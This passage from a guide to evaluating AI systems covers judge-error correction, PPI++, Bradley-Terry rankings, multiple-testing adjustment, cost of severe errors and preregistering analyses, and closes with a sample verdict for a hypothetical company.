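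Having the systems answer each question several times also helps only to a limited extent. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, the smallest lead the test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten. Collecting more answers would lower it only slightly, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

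### Correcting for a judge's errors

If a model judge makes random mistakes, the win rate moves towards 50%. Let w be the true win rate and q the chance that the judge picks the better answer. The measured win rate will then be about

w × q + (1 − w) × (1 − q)

If w is 70% and q is 66%, this gives 0.70 × 0.66 + 0.30 × 0.34 = 56%. A clear advantage now looks slight, so the company would need about 477 pairs to detect it instead of 47.

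The evaluator can recover w by reversing the formula: w = (measured rate + q − 1) / (2q − 1). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a more general version for judges that make one kind of mistake more often than another. But the correction increases the uncertainty. With 500 pairs, the measured 56% has an interval of 52% to 61%, while the corrected 70% has an interval of 56% to 84%. The true range is wider still because q is only an estimate.

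Systematic bias is more dangerous because it can reverse the result. Suppose the general model is slightly better, and the assistant's true win rate is 45%. The judge recognises the better answer 90% of the time when the assistant wrote it, but only 70% of the time when the general model did. The assistant's measured win rate is then 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 57%. Judging more pairs would narrow the interval around 57% without correcting the bias.

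*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a language-model judge reversed the ranking of two models. On a set of biology questions, the small model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the confidence interval for the difference was entirely on Qwen's side of zero. The judge was hardly better than chance at marking Gemma's answers but moderately good at marking Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both scores with a single set of error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind.

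A method called PPI++ did better because it used separate human labels for each model. It put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead, at 14.9 points. PPI++ starts from the human verdicts and uses the judge only to adjust them. Suppose engineers assess 80 pairs and prefer the assistant in 60%. The judge picks the assistant in 66% of the same 80 pairs and in 70% of another 480. The judge's figure is 4 points higher on the new pairs, so the evaluator raises the engineers' 60% by part of that difference. Adding half of it, for example, would give 62%. The less closely the judge's verdicts match the engineers', the smaller the share of the difference added.

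*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that the simple correction gave intervals for real win rates that were too wide to be useful. PPI++ was more precise, but its intervals still averaged 27 to 30 points wide. A poor judge therefore saves less expert time than it seems to.

The choice of judge also adds error. In Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), it caused more of the variation in a safety test than anything else. Standard errors that ignored such choices were 53 to 70% too small. Running more tasks doesn't reduce this error. Using three judges and three prompt versions, instead of one of each, cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

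### Comparing three or more systems

A researcher who adds the base model has three systems and three win rates. The Bradley-Terry model summarises them by giving each system a strength s, so that the chance that system i beats system j is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

Standard software finds the strengths that best fit the results. Only the differences between strengths matter, so the evaluator can set one of them to zero. If the base model has a strength of 0, the general model 0.4 and the assistant 0.7, the assistant should beat the general model 57% of the time and the base model 67% of the time. GDPval-AA's Elo ratings use the same curve on a different scale.

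The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the systems can be ranked in one consistent order. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the assistant beats the general model 60% of the time, the general model beats the base model 60% of the time, and the base model beats the assistant 60% of the time, all three get the same strength, so the predicted win rate is 50% for every pair, which is wrong for all three. The evaluator should therefore publish the win rate for each pair beside the strengths.

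The basic Bradley-Terry model also has no way to represent ties. Many evaluators count each tie as half a win, while *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) favours an extended version of the model that gives ties their own probability. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that Bradley-Terry rankings did poorly when many comparisons ended in ties, which is likely when two assistants are about equally good.

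A ranking can also depend heavily on who judges the answers. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five model judges compare answers from nine systems in 4,000 cases where a person had already voted. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the human ranking and 0 means no relation, the judges' rankings scored from 0.17 to 0.89. People's votes clearly separated 23 pairs of systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked the voters' winner in 22 of these pairs. GPT-6 Luna found a significant winner in only 14, and in seven of those it favoured the system that the voters had ranked lower. The voters were ordinary users, who may have preferred worse answers.

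### Reporting each kind of work separately

The made-up company now has results for all three kinds of work. On 20 verification tasks, one system passed and the other failed. The general model passed 16 of these and the assistant passed four.

| Work | Tasks | Assistant | General model | Result for the assistant (95% interval) | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 80 | 30% passed | 45% passed | −15 points (−25 to −5) | 0.01 | 0.04 |
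| Scripting | 100 | 58% passed | 48% passed | +10 points (0 to 20) | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Triage notes | 100 | preferred in 60 | preferred in 40 | 60% win rate (50 to 70) | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The last column adjusts p for the number of tests. With three independent tests of equally good systems, the chance that at least one gives a p below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Holm's method, which the software library *evalci* (2026) includes, multiplies the smallest p by three, the next by two and the largest by one, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. This can change conclusions. When Soumik tested 20 combinations of a judge and a method for reducing its bias, five seemed to improve agreement with people, but only three remained significant after the correction.

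A single average would hide the most useful finding, that the general model is better at verification. It would also depend on how much weight each task gets. If the company does equal amounts of verification and scripting, the assistant trails by 2.5 points on average. If 70% of the work is scripting, it leads by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 points, with an interval from −5 to 10. The triage result can't go into this average because a win rate and a difference in pass rates are on different scales.

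A company that can use both systems has little need for an average, but one that must choose a single system for everything may still need it. That company should base the weights on its own records and publish the separate results before the average.

### Weighing cost and severe errors

Patwardhan and colleagues' cost estimates for GDPval include the time an expert spends reviewing a model's work and redoing it when it isn't good enough. The same approach works for scripts. Suppose writing a script by hand costs $120 of an engineer's time and reviewing one costs $20, while the assistant costs $2 per script and the general model $0.50.

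- Assistant: 2 + 20 + 0.42 × 120 = $72.40
- General model: 0.50 + 20 + 0.52 × 120 = $82.90

The assistant saves $10.50 per script, even though it costs four times as much to run. But its lead could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points, so the true result could range from a loss of $1.50 to a saving of $22.50 per script. The company should include this range in its business case, along with any annual licence fee.

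These figures assume that the review catches every faulty script. One that gets through and corrupts a design could cost $50,000. If that happened once in 1,000 scripts, it would add an average of $50 per script, far more than the assistant saves.

A test of 100 scripts can't measure such a rare event. If neither system makes a severe error, the true rate for each could still be as high as 3%, since at that rate 100 scripts would all be clean about 5% of the time. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 clean scripts. If one system makes four severe errors and the other makes one, all on different tasks, the p-value is 0.38, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

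It is therefore better to treat severe errors separately from the average. The company can decide beforehand which errors would rule a system out until the cause is fixed. It can also add tasks that are likely to trigger such errors, and limit what any script can delete or overwrite.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

For the scripting result, the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p of 0.08, while the original version, which uses an approximation, gives one just under 0.05. An evaluator who tried both and published only the second could call the assistant's lead significant. Changing the treatment of ties, leaving out refusals or adding tasks until p falls below 0.05 can have the same effect.

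In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) measured how easily the choice of prompt and settings can create false findings. They asked language models to look for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common, and to find a fall in calories where there was none. Some of the 11 prompts and settings produced the false result. About 73% of these false results disappeared when they used the next model released. They recommend writing down the whole procedure before a new model comes out, then running it on that model. A buyer can get similar protection by holding back tasks that nobody has used for tuning.

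Before the first run, the evaluator should write down:

- the main result for each kind of work, and the test and interval for it
- how to count ties, refusals and missing answers
- which judges to use, and whether to adjust for length
- the number of tasks, and when to stop
- the smallest lead that would change the decision

The last item also matters if the company hopes to show that a cheaper system is just as good. For that, the whole interval has to lie within a margin chosen in advance, such as five points either way. A p-value above 0.05 isn't enough. The scripting interval of 0 to 20 points extends well beyond a five-point margin.

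*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such margins and also compares a model with itself. A company can do the same by giving its graders two sets of answers from one system. If one set wins far more than half the pairs, something is wrong with the procedure.

Evaluators sometimes have to change their plans, and they should then publish the change so that readers can judge how much it matters. Han and Kim disclosed that they dropped one of their six planned judges after seeing some results. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what medical answers leave out, lists each planned analysis beside the one its researchers ran. The list shows that they scored empty answers, which the plan excluded, and that under the original rule the result for one of six models would not have been statistically significant.

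### A sample verdict

Suppose that the company followed its plan, that neither system made a severe error on the scripts, and that engineers rated 64 of the assistant's triage notes and 57 of the general model's as good enough to use. Its verdict could read:

In November 2026, both systems worked on the same tasks with the same documents, tools and budget. The general model did better on verification, passing 45% of 80 tasks against the assistant's 30%. Its true lead is probably between 5 and 25 points. The assistant did better on scripts, passing 58% of 100 against the general model's 48%, and engineers preferred its triage notes in 60 of 100 cases. Either of these two results could be due to chance, but they do not show that the systems are equally good. More than a third of each system's notes were not good enough to use. Neither system made a severe error on the scripts, but the true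 rate could be as high as 3%, so engineers should review every script. The company should use the general model for verification. Before paying for the assistant, it should test both systems on about 200 new scripts. These results apply to the versions tested and to similar work.
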